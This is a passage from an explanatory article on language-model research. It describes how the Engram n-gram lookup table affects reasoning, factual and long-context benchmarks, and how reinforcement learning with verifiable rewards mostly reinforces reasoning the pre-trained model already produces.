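| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The lookup table raised reasoning scores by about as much as factual ones, though one might expect it to help mainly with facts. The largest gain reported was on reasoning problems. Some of these differences could be noise, since there was only one run of each model. A third model, with a lookup table three times as large, did better on most tests, including two of school-level mathematics, but its HumanEval score fell back to 38.4 and its MATH score did not improve further.

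Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the work the table saves the network. In earlier research, an ordinary model took about six layers to put together the meaning of "Diana, Princess of Wales". Its internal state at first reflected only the country of Wales, then a royal title, and finally the person. With the table, the network can look up much of this in one step and use the remaining layers for something else. Consistent with this, the internal states at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the ordinary one. The table also seems to free attention for distant text. After extra training on long documents, the Engram model found 97% of the items in a test that hides several facts in a long passage, compared with 84% for the ordinary model.

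The table can't replace the rest of the network. In smaller models, the loss was lowest when the table got about a fifth to a quarter of the weights split between the table and the experts, and it rose when the table got much more. Adding 4-grams under a fixed budget made the results slightly worse, probably because they took space from the more frequent pairs and triples.

When the researchers switched off the table, the trained model kept only 29 to 44% of its scores on factual questions but 81 to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension. They didn't draw conclusions about reasoning from this test, because a network trained to rely on a table may fail unpredictably without it. Still, the result shows that much of this model's factual knowledge depends on sequences of two or three tokens, while its ability to use a passage mostly doesn't. The 2024 claim groups the two together. An ordinary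 network has no such table and may handle them differently.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about the order of learning, because early layers are not the same as early training. Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetworks, however, form early in training and are also largely in the first layer. If learning n-grams delays other learning, a model with the table should reach a given ability sooner. There is some evidence of this for long documents. An Engram model that stopped pre-training after 82% of the steps, and then got the same extra training on long text, predicted long documents about as well as the fully trained ordinary model. It also did better on six of eight kinds of long-context task.

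### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

The models of 2026 gained much of their reasoning ability in a later stage of training, which the 2024 claim does not cover. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes this as a standard part of training that researchers widely regard as essential for reasoning. But according to *Guided-RLVR* (2026), it mostly reinforces reasoning that the pre-trained model already tends to produce, and rarely reaches correct solutions that the pre-trained model is unlikely to produce. A solution with a probability of 1 in 1,000 turns up in fewer than 2% of batches of 16 attempts, and training can't reward an attempt that the model never makes. *Guided-RLVR* therefore steers some of the attempts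 towards these unlikely solutions.
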